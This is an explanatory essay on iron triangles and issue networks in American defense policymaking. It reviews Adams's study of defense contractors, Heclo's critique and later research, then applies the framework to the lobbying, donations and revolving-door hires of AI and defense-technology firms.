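# Iron triangles and issue networks in AI and defense policymaking

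## The iron triangle and Gordon Adams's account of defense contracting

An iron triangle is a stable alliance between a government agency, the congressional committees that oversee and fund it, and an interest group with a stake in the agency's work. Each supplies something the other two need, and together they keep outsiders from influencing policy. The term comes from the study of American government, and writers have applied it to subjects ranging from railroad rates to navel oranges. In the best-known case, weapons buying, the three members are the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the House and Senate committees that handle defense, and the companies that make the weapons.

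The classic account of the iron triangle in defense contracting is Gordon Adams's *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981), a study of eight large contractors and how they reached officials and legislators. There is strong evidence that such ties exist, but later research is mixed on whether they change which weapons the country buys and from whom.

### What each corner gives and gets

In a congressional district with a large aircraft plant, the plant's workers vote, and local shops and suppliers depend on it. The company can also send campaign money through a political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects donations, usually from managers and shareholders, and passes them to candidates. According to Barry Mitnick's encyclopedia entry *Iron Triangles*, members of Congress seek seats on the committees that deal with their district's main industry. In return for the firm's votes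 and money, they can use those seats to push bills that help the industry and block bills that hurt it.

Levitt and Snyder (1995), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, estimated that an extra $100 per resident in federal spending is worth about two percent of the popular vote to a sitting House member. Transfer payments, such as pensions, had no such effect. Raw comparisons can hide the effect of spending because members who expect a tough race may try hardest to get federal money. Levitt and Snyder therefore used spending in other districts as a stand-in, since it has little to do with the strength of the local challenger.

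The agency depends on Congress for its budget. Mitnick points out that legislators find it hard to measure how well an agency performs, so they go by press coverage and complaints from the industry. An agency that keeps the industry content therefore draws fewer complaints and faces gentler hearings. In defense, the agency also courts members of Congress directly. *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process* (Rock 1986), an essay by an Army lieutenant colonel, describes the legislative liaison offices that each service runs and the favors they provide alongside their ordinary work. The Pentagon spent more than $2 million in fiscal year 1982 entertaining members of Congress, their staffs and their spouses. One Air Force wing flew 35 senators that year.

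The agency gives the firm contracts and gets expertise in return. Officials cannot judge a radar or a missile without technical information, and the company that builds it usually has the most. The company can also offer officials jobs. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms those posts oversee or buy from. Mitnick's best example comes from outside defense, at the Interstate Commerce Commission, which used to regulate railroads and trucking. Of the last eleven commissioners to leave before a 1970 study, nine went to work in the industry or as lawyers for it, and the other two retired.

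The arrangement lasts mostly because none of the three has much reason to leave it. Outsiders also have little reason to intervene, because the subject is technical and the benefits go to a few firms and towns while the cost is spread thinly over every taxpayer. Even a president can be an outsider. Jimmy Carter used his farewell address to complain of fragmented power that special interests exploited, and *Interest Groups, Iron Triangles and Representative Institutions in American National Government* (Gais, Peterson and Walker, 1984) starts from his sense of being trapped.

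An iron triangle can work without anyone breaking a law or acting in bad faith. Mitnick himself calls the model too simple, because many officials see themselves as stewards of the public interest and behave that way. He also says the triangle is stable only if the incentives stay the same and no new actors arrive. In many areas of regulation, new actors did arrive. From the early 1970s, consumer groups gave Congress and the agencies a rival source of information. By then appeals courts had begun to review the substance of agency decisions, and presidents occasionally stepped in. With six players, the industry is no longer certain to win, and Mitnick calls the result a "jelly hexagon."

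### Where the idea came from

The idea of the iron triangle is older than the phrase. In 1939 the political scientist Ernest Griffith wrote that Washington has "whirlpools" of activity around particular problems. He thought the legislators, administrators, lobbyists and scholars in one whirlpool dealt with one another more than members of Congress generally deal with one another. J. Leiper Freeman's *The Political Process* (1955) describes this pattern in one agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and the committees and groups around it. In 1964 Douglass Cater called such circles "subgovernments," meaning alliances that cut across the legislative and executive branches and include "key operatives from outside."

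Profwork's *Iron Triangles*, a teaching page, also credits Cater with the triangle metaphor, though the Cater passage it quotes uses the word "subgovernments." The earliest printed use collected in Popik's *Iron Triangle* is from 1973, in the journalist Theodore White's book on the 1972 presidential election. White described lobbies, committees and bureaus that "wash each other's hands with influence, information and favors." He credited the phrase to political scientists, so it was probably in circulation before he printed it. By 1988 the phrase had become loose enough for President Reagan to apply it to Congress, special interests and the news media, leaving out executive agencies.

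People often confuse the iron triangle with the military-industrial complex. President Eisenhower introduced the latter term in his farewell address of January 17, 1961, to describe the combination of a huge permanent military and a large arms industry, and he warned against its "unwarranted influence." He was concerned with the influence of a whole sector on national life, and he also worried about the universities. An iron triangle is narrower and consists of particular parties making particular exchanges in one policy area. It also includes Congress as a full partner, whereas Eisenhower reportedly dropped the word "congressional" from a late draft to avoid scolding the legislature. Mitnick treats the complex as one example of an iron triangle, which seems right for the part of it that concerns budgets and contracts.

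Regulatory capture is a related but different idea, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. In Marver Bernstein's 1955 version, which Mitnick summarizes, reformers create an agency and then lose interest, leaving the regulated industry as the only group still paying attention. Capture requires only the agency and the industry, with Congress either inattentive or on the industry's side. In an iron triangle, congressional committees take an active part in the exchange, and all three parties gain. The Pentagon also mostly buys from arms companies rather than regulating them, so the natural worry is that it buys the wrong things or pays too much.

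### Adams's study of eight contractors

The military services work out what they need, and the president sends Congress a budget request that covers it. The armed services committees then write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy and authorizes programs, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws, which other committees write. At either stage, members can cut a program, add to it, or continue it after the service has stopped asking for it. Rock's *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (2014), published by the Air Force Research Institute, presents the use of this power as a conflict between local interests and strategic needs. Its example is the A-7 attack plane, which stayed in the budget for years although the Air Force wanted no more.

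Adams directed military research at the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group in New York, from 1976 to 1982, according to the Wilson Center's *Gordon Adams*. The eight companies he studied were Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. After decades of mergers, their defense businesses are now mostly part of the five main prime contractors, which hold the largest weapons contracts: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. For each company, Adams examined its contracts and research money, Washington office, PAC contributions, hiring of government personnel and seats on federal advisory committees.

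Adams's argument centers on research money. More than 60 percent of all federal research and development funding at the time went to aerospace and defense programs under the Pentagon, NASA and the Department of Energy. The companies doing that research sat on advisory committees with the officials who paid for it, and people moved between the companies and the agencies. So specialists on both sides were defining new weapons, and new missions for them, long before most members of Congress heard of either. By the time a program reached a committee vote, there was little discussion of whether the country needed it. Adams granted that some closeness between buyer and builder is inevitable and does not always harm the public.

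Adams's complaint, as quoted by Rock, was that the flow of people and money "excludes outsiders and alternative perspectives." He thought the insiders were also harmed, becoming "unwitting victims of their own isolation," sure that they were serving the public because nobody around them disagreed. This is subtler than a charge of corruption and harder to answer, because it can apply to sincere people. Adams also relied on the iron triangle concept, which Hugh Heclo had already called badly incomplete in a 1978 essay reprinted in *The Relationship Between Politics and Administration*.

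Figures from the period give an idea of the size of these channels. Contractor PACs were quite new. A 1974 campaign law had barred government contractors from forming them until Congress repealed that part of it, as Rock recounts, so Adams caught that channel in its first years. The Washington offices were better established, and the taxpayer was covering part of their cost. In 1977 the Defense Contract Audit Agency went through the accounts of ten major contractors and found that they had charged a good deal of lobbying to the government. Rock lists some of the items:

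- Rockwell International claimed $17,185 for 100 prints of a film promoting its B-1 bomber.
- Lockheed claimed $22,032 for executives and their spouses to attend air shows in Paris and England.
- Martin Marietta claimed $181,000 for building rapport with members of Congress from states where it had offices.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a bomber program, but they are evidence of how ordinary the practice had become. In October 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger prohibited contractors from charging lobbying costs to the government. A Lockheed executive said he had no problem with the rule and did not expect it to cost the company much.

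The revolving door was bigger, and official reports probably undercounted it. The Pentagon had to send the Senate a yearly list of officers and senior civilians who had moved to contractors. In the mid-1980s, Rock put the average at about 540 a year, with about 25 people moving the other way. But a 1975 study had found that roughly a third of those who should have reported did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Link Between Defense, Contractor Responsibilities* describes a later survey by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, covering 30,126 former Pentagon officials who had left for private jobs over two years. From 658 returned questionnaires, the auditors estimated that 5,755 of these officials worked for military contractors, or nearly 2,900 a year. The two counts use somewhat different cut-offs for rank and pay, but these are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap on their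 own.

Gaps like this explain why Adams put so much hope in disclosure. He proposed changing the reporting rules to curb some of the companies' political power, and he suggested ways to open the triangle to more scrutiny from the public and from Congress as a whole. The existing rules were weak because the 1946 lobbying law had lobbyists file reports with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, neither of whom could investigate, and the government had no agreed definition of lobbying to enforce.

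Disclosure has improved since then, and the totals are now easy to find, but they have not shrunk. The arms industry spent more than $139 million on lobbying in 2023 and employed 904 lobbyists, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024). In the first months of 2026, the PACs of 11 contractors, a group that now includes the AI-focused weapons maker Anduril, gave about $4.7 million to federal campaigns and party committees, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*. If Adams hoped that publicity alone would loosen the triangle, these totals give little reason to think it has.

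### Do the ties change decisions?

All of this shows that contractors, officials and legislators have close ties, but not that those ties influence any contract award. A company might hire a retired general and still win only the work it would have won anyway.

Committee seats are the most heavily studied link. The usual test is whether states and districts with members on the defense committees receive more defense money. A correlation wouldn't show that seats bring contracts, because members from places with many defense plants seek those seats. Even so, little of the work done between the 1970s and Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) found that committee assignments or seniority much affected who got military contracts.

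The Second World War is an unusually clean case because the government placed enormous orders in a short time. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of contract spending across the states from 1940 to 1944, tested whether spending depended on industrial capacity or presidential election politics. A state's general industry in 1939 and its ability to build aircraft predicted its contracts well, while its chance of tipping the electoral college predicted them weakly or not at all. Spending did not surge before the 1944 vote either. But because the study tests a president's motives in a national emergency, it is weaker evidence about how a subcommittee chair behaves in an ordinary year.

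Rundquist and Carsey's *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002) covers peacetime procurement from 1963 to 1995. Ten states received 75 percent of all defense contracts and spending after the war, which may reflect the location of aircraft plants and shipyards more than politics. Rundquist and Carsey argue that local economies and the organization of Congress work together, and that a state's past representation on the defense committees affects its representation now. On their account, plants lead to committee seats and seats help to protect plants, so it matters less which came first, and after thirty years the two effects can't be separated. This is close to what the iron triangle model predicts, though it suggests that political influence does more to preserve the existing distribution of contracts than to change it.

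Some of the weak results may also come from poor measurement. PoliSciData's *Spending vs Funding in Budget Research* revisited a 2016 finding by Berry and Fowler that committee positions had no link to the distribution of federal money. Berry and Fowler had measured spending, which is what agencies eventually pay out. The paper instead examined what Congress had appropriated for military construction and found strong political influence. This is good evidence that committees steer what they directly control, but weaker evidence about weapons. Congress approves barracks and runways project by project at named bases, whereas a fighter jet has suppliers in dozens of states.

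*The American Warfare State* suggests that older studies might also have missed something because they treated a defense dollar as equally important everywhere. A town whose only employer is a missile plant needs that money far more than a big city with the same plant and a hundred other employers. The members of Congress who fight hardest for a program should then come from the places that depend on it most, whether or not those places receive the most money. By contrast, *Weapons Under Fire* (1997) used case studies of a representative sample of major weapons programs and rejected the view that pork (spending meant to please a home district) and misconduct are both widespread and decisive.

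Donations look even less like a purchase. Defense firms and people connected with them gave about $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defense procurement, or about one dollar given for every ten thousand spent. If donations bought contracts, the return would be so high that firms would surely give more. Tripathi (2017), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, studied contractor giving to House members from 1980 to 1994 and found that the size of the defense budget was a primary factor behind it, so donations seem at least partly to follow the budget. They may still buy access or maintain goodwill, neither of which would show up as a contract.

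Darleen Druyun is a very clear example of the revolving door between the Pentagon and its contractors. A Pentagon official, she took a senior job at Boeing in 2003 after favoring the company in contracting decisions. The Project On Government Oversight's *The Politics of Contracting* called hers the worst case of the revolving door in recent memory. It is hard to know how far to generalize from her. The group's later report *Brass Parachutes*, though very critical of the revolving door, concedes that the vast majority of the people it identified broke no law or regulation.

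Most of these tests measure where the money goes, but Adams's strongest claim was about what it buys. Rock reports a standard argument against Adams, that contractors have little hold over Congress because a weapon has already beaten its competitors by the time its budget is large enough to draw serious review. After that, a company can influence only how many the government orders. But Rock adds that contractors do have influence earlier, when they are teaching the Pentagon what the latest technology can do, and this supports Adams because that is the stage he was worried about. A table of contracts by district cannot show whether officials wrote a requirement with one company's product in mind, or whether there was a cheaper alternative that nobody proposed. Testing for that would mean comparing the services' early requirements with what the firms were pitching to them at the time, and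 much of that paperwork is classified or belongs to the companies.

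## Hugh Heclo's issue networks

Hugh Heclo, an American political scientist, published "Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment" in 1978, three years before Adams's study of the weapons makers. In the text reprinted in *The Relationship Between Politics and Administration*, he criticized older studies of farm, water and public-works policy. Much of their evidence was already dated. Among the studies that Gais and colleagues list, Freeman's covered the Bureau of Indian Affairs from 1928 to the late 1940s, and Arthur Maass's covered the Army Corps of Engineers in the 1940s.

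Heclo called the iron triangle concept "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete." He accepted that small closed circles existed, but argued that people looking for them overlooked a much larger crowd with a growing influence on government. He called this crowd an issue network, meaning a large, shifting set of people who know a policy problem well and know one another through it, with no one clearly in control. He thought it nearly impossible, for example, to say who controlled national policy on abortion, income redistribution, consumer protection or energy.

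Heclo traced the change to the growth of government. As the federal government took on harder problems, more people gained a stake in the solutions, and officials relied more on specialists. In the older view of public administration, an official mostly needed enough power to carry out a policy. By the 1970s, officials were often unsure which policy was right, so they had to consult whoever had a reputation for knowing.

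### How a network differs from a triangle

An iron triangle has a few members who stay for years, while an issue network has many who constantly come and go, and it is hard to tell where the network ends. Heclo's examples range from people who speak at a local planning hearing to a professor whom the White House quietly calls for an opinion. Anyone can join by following a problem closely and trying to do something about it. Formal training matters less than knowing the details of the particular debate.

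Triangles and networks also differ in their members' motives. Each member of a triangle has a direct economic interest in a fairly narrow program. In a network, material interest often comes second to intellectual or emotional commitment, and people come to treat the issue itself as their interest. A shipyard owner supports a new destroyer because his business could profit from it, whereas a naval analyst may have argued about destroyers for twenty years without profiting from their sale. Heclo includes powerful interest groups in networks too, so a company's presence in a policy debate doesn't show which kind of arrangement it is.

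The difference between triangles and networks that matters most for Adams's argument is control. The members of a triangle dominate their program, but as far as Heclo could tell, nobody dominates a network. Some people become leaders, mostly by being good at using other experts, but they can't shut anyone out.

What network members share is knowledge, and this is a weaker tie than it sounds. Heclo separates four kinds of group:

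- A shared-attention group, or "public," consists of people who are watching the same issue.
- A shared-knowledge group is an issue network. Its members have much the same information and similar ideas about how to identify a problem.
- A shared-action group is a coalition, whose members work together for a particular result.
- A shared-belief group is an ordinary interest organization.

Two economists who have read the same studies of oil prices belong to the same issue network even if they reached opposite conclusions. They become a coalition only if they start working to pass the same bill.

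Heclo's main example is President Carter's energy plan. Experts with close ties to conservation-minded networks worked out the first version and largely bypassed the people concerned with the wider economy. The administration then made last-minute amendments, which leading economists and economic journalists noticed. Once the plan reached Congress, some participants tried to present the debate as a fight between big oil companies and consumers. That failed because too many others had joined in. Tax reformers, nuclear power specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs all brought their own concerns and analyses.

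Carter had called the energy problem the "moral equivalent of war", but nobody could quickly turn the many people who knew about energy into a coalition, let alone one that agreed with him. This is good evidence that knowledge does not produce agreement. It is weaker evidence against iron triangles, because a national energy plan affects almost everyone, while a triangle controls something much smaller, like a dam or a price support.

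### Networks on top of triangles

Heclo wrote that networks "overlay" the older triangles and make them less predictable, but that it would be "foolish to suggest" that networks would replace them. A small circle of insiders had quietly managed Social Security for a generation before it became controversial. The Army Corps of Engineers had been the textbook case of a subgovernment until environmentalists got involved. In both cases the agency, its committees and its usual clients remained, but they now had to deal with people they could once ignore.

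Heclo also considered whether the commotion might pass and the familiar triangles return. He thought there was a stronger case that the changes would last, partly because government had accumulated so many policies that changing one now disturbed several others and brought in the people who cared about those.

### What Heclo thought the country gained and lost

Heclo saw some advantages in issue networks. Voters had become less attached to parties and more interested in issues, so a government staffed by issue specialists suited them reasonably well. The specialists could also connect Congress with the executive branch, which the parties no longer did reliably. Congressional staff and agency officials might disagree about deregulating natural gas, but they used the same terms and understood each other's arguments.

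Networks also gave department heads more freedom to act. A new secretary could do little about a policy that a triangle controlled, but when many people were involved, the secretary could put together different combinations of support. Heclo's example is William Coleman, a transportation secretary who had to decide whether supersonic planes could land in the United States. Coleman held public hearings, which brought a wider range of people into a fixed quarrel between Concorde's supporters and opponents.

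The costs worried Heclo more, and democratic legitimacy was the largest. Appointed officials have no votes of their own, and the closer they get to the specialists, the less they see of ordinary citizens. He thought the habits of experts made this worse in four ways:

- **Complexity:** Elections reduce hard questions to a few choices that voters can understand. Experts earn their reputations by finding complications.
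- **Consensus:** Politicians trade one issue against another to reach agreement. Activists who want the right answer tend to see such trades as impure.
- **Confidence:** Voters expect leaders to sound sure of themselves. An official who knows the subject well, and has committed activists to placate, sounds tentative.
- **Closure:** A vote ends an argument. Among experts there is always another study, and the biggest rewards go to people who overturn accepted wisdom.

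Jordan's *Iron Triangles, Woolly Corporatism and Elastic Nets* (1981) similarly described issue networks as badly structured for resolving conflicts and reaching authoritative decisions. Heclo feared that the public would hear so many expert claims and counterclaims that it would stop believing any of them. He cited a University of Michigan survey in which the share of Americans who thought quite a few of the people running the government didn't know what they were doing rose from 28 percent in 1964 to 52 percent in 1976. He granted that the rise had many causes. Vietnam and Watergate fell in the same years, so the figures provide little evidence about the effect of issue networks.

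Issue networks also weaken the president. A president can win over the members of a triangle with some of the material benefits they want, such as a dam, but these don't satisfy an activist who thinks a policy is wrong. Replacing the official in charge may only bring in someone else from the same network. Carter had few personal allies with the reputation the networks required. Of the three in his cabinet, Bert Lance resigned under pressure after six months, and Andrew Young and Griffin Bell faced calls to leave within about a year. Heclo's last concern was accountability. Political executives act in the name of the whole public but never face the voters, and he did not think the president or Congress could hold them to account very well, since both depend on the same specialists.

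### What later researchers found

Heclo's essay supports its argument with examples but has no systematic data on who takes part in policymaking. Gais, Peterson and Walker's 1984 article used a mail survey of national interest groups, and Walker describes the survey's design in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983). In 1980 and 1981 the researchers sent questionnaires to 913 groups from a Washington directory and got 564 usable replies. Only about a fifth of the groups were citizen groups, open to anyone who cared about the cause. Nearly all the rest recruited from a particular profession or industry.

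These numbers fit poorly with Heclo's account, because they suggest that most organized groups were still based on occupation. But over a third of the groups, such as those for fire chiefs and medical colleges, represented people in government or nonprofit work, and these groups do not much resemble the industry groups in an iron triangle either.

Gais and colleagues also point to changes inside Congress, including in farm policy, which had been one of the standard examples of a triangle. In the 1960s the House Agriculture Committee was the most conservative in the House. By about 1980 it was ideologically close to the House as a whole, and a Democrat from Brooklyn chaired its subcommittee on consumers and nutrition. The survey is much less useful for defense because Walker excluded individual corporations and trade unions, so Boeing and Lockheed could appear in it only through their trade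 associations.

The American Bar Foundation's *The Hollow Core* (1993), by John Heinz and three co-authors, covers agriculture, energy, health and labor policy. The researchers interviewed 800 lobbyists, 300 officials and people from over 300 interest groups, and mapped who dealt with whom. In all four areas, the map was empty in the middle, where a few powerful brokers should have appeared if they ran policy. Heinz and his co-authors concluded that closed circles of interest groups do not make the major decisions.

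Members of the same team had also developed a way to test whether the same organizations turn up repeatedly. For any two decisions, let *a* be the number of organizations that took part in both, *b* the number that took part in only the first, *c* the number that took part in only the second, and *d* the number that took part in neither. The measure is (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*). It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that organizations that took part in one decision were more likely to take part in the other. When the researchers also considered whether each organization was for or against, they found that alliances were very unstable. The two sides lined up as left against right only in labor policy.

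Dowding (1995), in *Model or Metaphor?*, admired this work but pointed out a gap. The maps showed interest groups contacting officials, so the officials may have occupied the empty middle. Heinz and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not tell whether those officials were neutral go-betweens, players with their own aims, or captives of particular groups. This gap is serious for the iron triangle because officials and legislators make up two of its three corners. Defense was also not among the four policy areas studied.

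A later project randomly sampled 98 national policy issues and collected information on more than 1,200 organized interests. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) reports that business and occupational groups were clearly richer than citizen groups, but that the resources on each side of a given issue tended to be fairly even. This balance is at odds with iron triangles, which are supposed to keep out evenly matched opponents, though a few of the 98 issues could still have been closed.

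*Political Language, Causal Stories, and Pesticide Regulation* (Kiel and Nownes, 1994) compares the witnesses at two sets of House Agriculture Committee hearings on the main pesticide law. The 1947 hearings had 13 witnesses, from industry, farming and government, and none from citizen or labor groups. The 1987 hearings had 51, including 17 in the citizen and labor category, among them the Sierra Club and Ralph Nader. The 1987 hearings took four days rather than one, which would produce a longer list anyway, but the extra days don't easily explain why the citizen and labor share rose from zero to a third.

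Manufacturers also changed their behavior. They had once paid little attention to public opinion, and before the 1960s they named products after the active chemical. As opposition grew, they chose less threatening names and developed a public defense of pesticides' purpose. Kiel and Nownes conclude that the pesticide subgovernment had ceased to exist by the 1980s, but the hearings alone are not enough evidence for that. Industry still had 19 witnesses, more than any other category, and witnesses who testify don't necessarily influence the bill.

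### Do the terms explain anything?

British researchers turned the contrast into a scale. Their nearest equivalent to an iron triangle is a "policy community," a small and stable group of officials and favored interests. R. A. W. Rhodes put policy communities at one end of the scale and issue networks at the other, with professional, intergovernmental and producer networks in between. *Sub-Governments, Policy Communities and Networks* (Jordan, 1990) connects the British work with the older American research on subgovernments.

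In 1992 David Marsh and Rhodes formally defined the two ends, the policy community and the issue network. A policy community has very few members, deliberately excludes some groups, and keeps much the same membership, values and results over time. Every member has something to exchange, and leaders can commit their own organizations to a deal. In an issue network, access and contact fluctuate, conflict is always present, and many participants have little to offer, so officials consult them rather than bargain with them. Marsh and Rhodes add that power in an issue network is unequal and that one side's gain tends to be another's loss. This usefully corrects Heclo, because a debate that no one controls can still be very lopsided.

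Dowding objected that all of this is description. When the British government privatized the water industry, the established policy community could not agree on regulation, and environmental groups and the European Community joined the argument. Saying that an issue network replaced the policy community describes what happened but doesn't explain why the community broke down. He also complained that the Marsh and Rhodes scale mixes causes with effects. It lists the kinds of interest involved and the amount of agreement as separate features, when the first probably produces much of the second. He thought the explanation lies in the resources participants bring to the bargaining, such as money, information, legal authority and reputation.

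Rhodes and Marsh had answered an earlier version of this criticism at a 1994 conference, saying that Dowding had ignored their theory of "power dependence," in which each side holds resources that the other needs and tries to avoid becoming the dependent one. Dowding admitted the omission. But he thought the theory was really about bargaining, which was his own point, and he noted that the term was missing from the index of both books in which Marsh and Rhodes had supposedly applied it. Carlsson (1996), in *Policy Networks as Collective Action*, agreed that the approach lacked a theoretical framework and proposed basing one on the theory of collective action.

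In *RE Policy Networks*, a post to an academic forum, Campbell (1995) suggests that as American scholars moved from "iron triangle" to "issue network," they paid less attention to power and the status quo and more to ideas and change. Dowding accepted that the shape of a network can sometimes have effects of its own, since people who deal with one another repeatedly and share many contacts find it easier to build trust.

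Dowding seems right that the labels explain little by themselves. His objection weakens the British scale more than Heclo's account, because Heclo at least named a cause, the growth of government. A label can also be useful if it helps an observer decide where to look.

### Telling one from the other

Heclo's contrast, the Marsh and Rhodes scale and the pesticide case suggest some signs that an outsider could check, mostly from public records.

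| What to look at | Nearer an iron triangle | Nearer an issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at committee hearings | Producers, their customers and friendly officials | Opponents, citizen groups and outside experts as well |
| Who takes part from one decision to the next | Mostly the same organizations | A changing cast |
| What participants stand to gain | Contracts, budgets, votes or jobs | Often nothing material |
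| How they disagree | Over details, mostly in private | Over basic aims, in public, with rival experts |
| What producers do about public opinion | Very little | Campaigns, new names and slogans |
| Whether a deal holds | Usually, because leaders can commit their members | Less often, because others can reopen the question |

The revolving door is a poor way to tell an iron triangle from an issue network, because people change jobs in both. Former officials who open law firms or join trade associations may only be moving around a network, though Heclo remarked that observers naturally assume they are out to conquer some piece of the government. Knowing whether their new employer sells to their old office is more informative.

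A single field can also show signs of both an issue network and an iron triangle. Heclo listed strategic arms limitation among the subjects with their own community of quarrelling experts, at about the time Adams was collecting evidence of a closed circle around weapons contracts. Both could be right, since the people who argued about missile treaties were not necessarily the people who decided which company built the missiles. It is therefore safer to classify particular decisions than defense policy as a whole.

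## The iron triangle applied to AI firms, the Pentagon and Congress

Several research groups argue that AI and defense-technology firms are gaining the kind of influence that Adams found among weapons makers. Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War*, a report for the Quincy Institute and Brown University's Costs of War project, argues that these firms are winning a growing share of the Pentagon budget and political power along with it. Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a report for New York University's Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that industry leaders increasingly help decide how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees products they profit from.

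Critics usually call this arrangement a "complex" rather than an iron triangle. Hartung and Semler use Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* updates the phrase, as does Weinberger and Panter's *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense* appeared in a column called "The Iron Triangle," but that triangle consists of procurement officers, investors and policy analysts and does not include Congress.

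Critics have to prove more to show an iron triangle than to show a complex. Hartung and Semler's complex joins only the uniformed military and the arms industry, so they can make their case without looking at Congress, but an iron triangle also includes the congressional committees. Adams's channels (contracts, lobbying, donations, hiring and advisory seats) are a reasonable checklist.

### Contracts, lobbying and donations

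AI firms still get a small part of the Pentagon's money. The Bulletin analyzed nine that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or owned a sizable stake in a company that had. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for work with the nine in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of its nearly $1 trillion budget. The five main prime contractors together receive about a third of the Pentagon's yearly contract obligations.

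The nine firms' political spending has grown quickly from a low base. Their defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

I would not lean hard on either growth rate.

The 2024 elections, unlike those in 2022, included a presidential race, which may have raised donations generally. Some AI firms, such as Anthropic and xAI, did not exist ten years ago, so part of the growth in lobbying may simply come from new companies starting to lobby. The Bulletin also picked companies that had already won awards, so its figures can't show whether others lobbied as much without winning any.

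Toh and Ayoub's figures allow a comparison with the prime contractors. Palantir sells data-analysis software that the military uses for tasks such as finding targets and planning operations.

| Company | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
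| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.90 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.90 |

Palantir and Anduril still spend far less on lobbying than the established contractors, though Palantir's spending has roughly doubled since 2020 and Anduril's has tripled. Relative to its defense revenue, Palantir spends about thirty times as much as Lockheed Martin. Part of that gap arises because even a small company has to pay for a Washington office, and because Palantir also sells to civilian agencies. The ratio is better evidence of Palantir's ambition to influence policy than of its power to do so.

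Jobs are the weakest part of the exchange for a software company. The primes have spread the manufacture of major weapons across many congressional districts, and Toh and Ayoub think Anduril may be copying this. Anduril, which is based in California, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Mississippi and Rhode Island are the home states of the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, though a company can have ordinary reasons for building in either. A firm that mainly sells access to an AI model can offer far fewer local jobs.

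AI investors have borrowed a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates directly), spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown and Representative Katie Porter, who had both favored stricter regulation. In August 2025, a group including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman created a similar fund, Leading the Future, to oppose candidates who want to slow AI deployment. Unlike the contractor PACs that Adams studied, it threatens opponents as well as rewarding friends, and it focuses mainly on regulation rather than weapons contracts.

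### The revolving door

Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, traced links between the two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. According to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*, he found 21 former committee members and 10 former senior staff who had become defense contractors or lobbyists. At least four of the 31 went to technology firms or lobbied for them:

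- Mike Gallagher, a former member of the House committee, is an executive at Palantir.
- Jeff Miller, a former staffer, lobbies for Palantir.
- Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate committee, is Anduril's chief strategy officer.
- Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, lobbies for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. He previously lobbied for Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

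Only one of these four was a legislator. Whether 21 lawmakers in ten years is a lot depends on how many others left the committees in that time and did something else.

Vieson's case is the most troubling of the four because he still has a public role. He sits on a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy, and one of its tasks is to test ideas such as wider use of unmanned systems, which his client sells.

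People have also moved from the industry into senior government posts, and critics of AI firms point to several of them. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Obadal has promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but he can still favor the general approach to buying weapons that Anduril prefers.

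The Pentagon has asked Congress to loosen lobbying restrictions on former officials. Responsible Statecraft reports that the department's proposal for the 2027 NDAA would remove key restrictions that Senator John McCain introduced in 2017, including limits on officials lobbying the department for two years after they leave.

Some legislators also have a personal financial interest in the new firms, a link that was not among Adams's channels. Representative Lisa McClain, a member of the House committee, disclosed that her husband bought between $100,000 and $250,000 of stock in xAI in December 2025. xAI merged with SpaceX, another Pentagon contractor, two months later. Such a holding lets a member gain from a contractor's success even if the company never donates or builds a factory.

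### Advice from the firms

AI firms come closest to Adams's description when they act as advisers, because he worried most about early advice from insiders. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI startups at the time. But Congress had asked for the advice and voted on it, with support from both parties, so insiders hardly bypassed the legislature.

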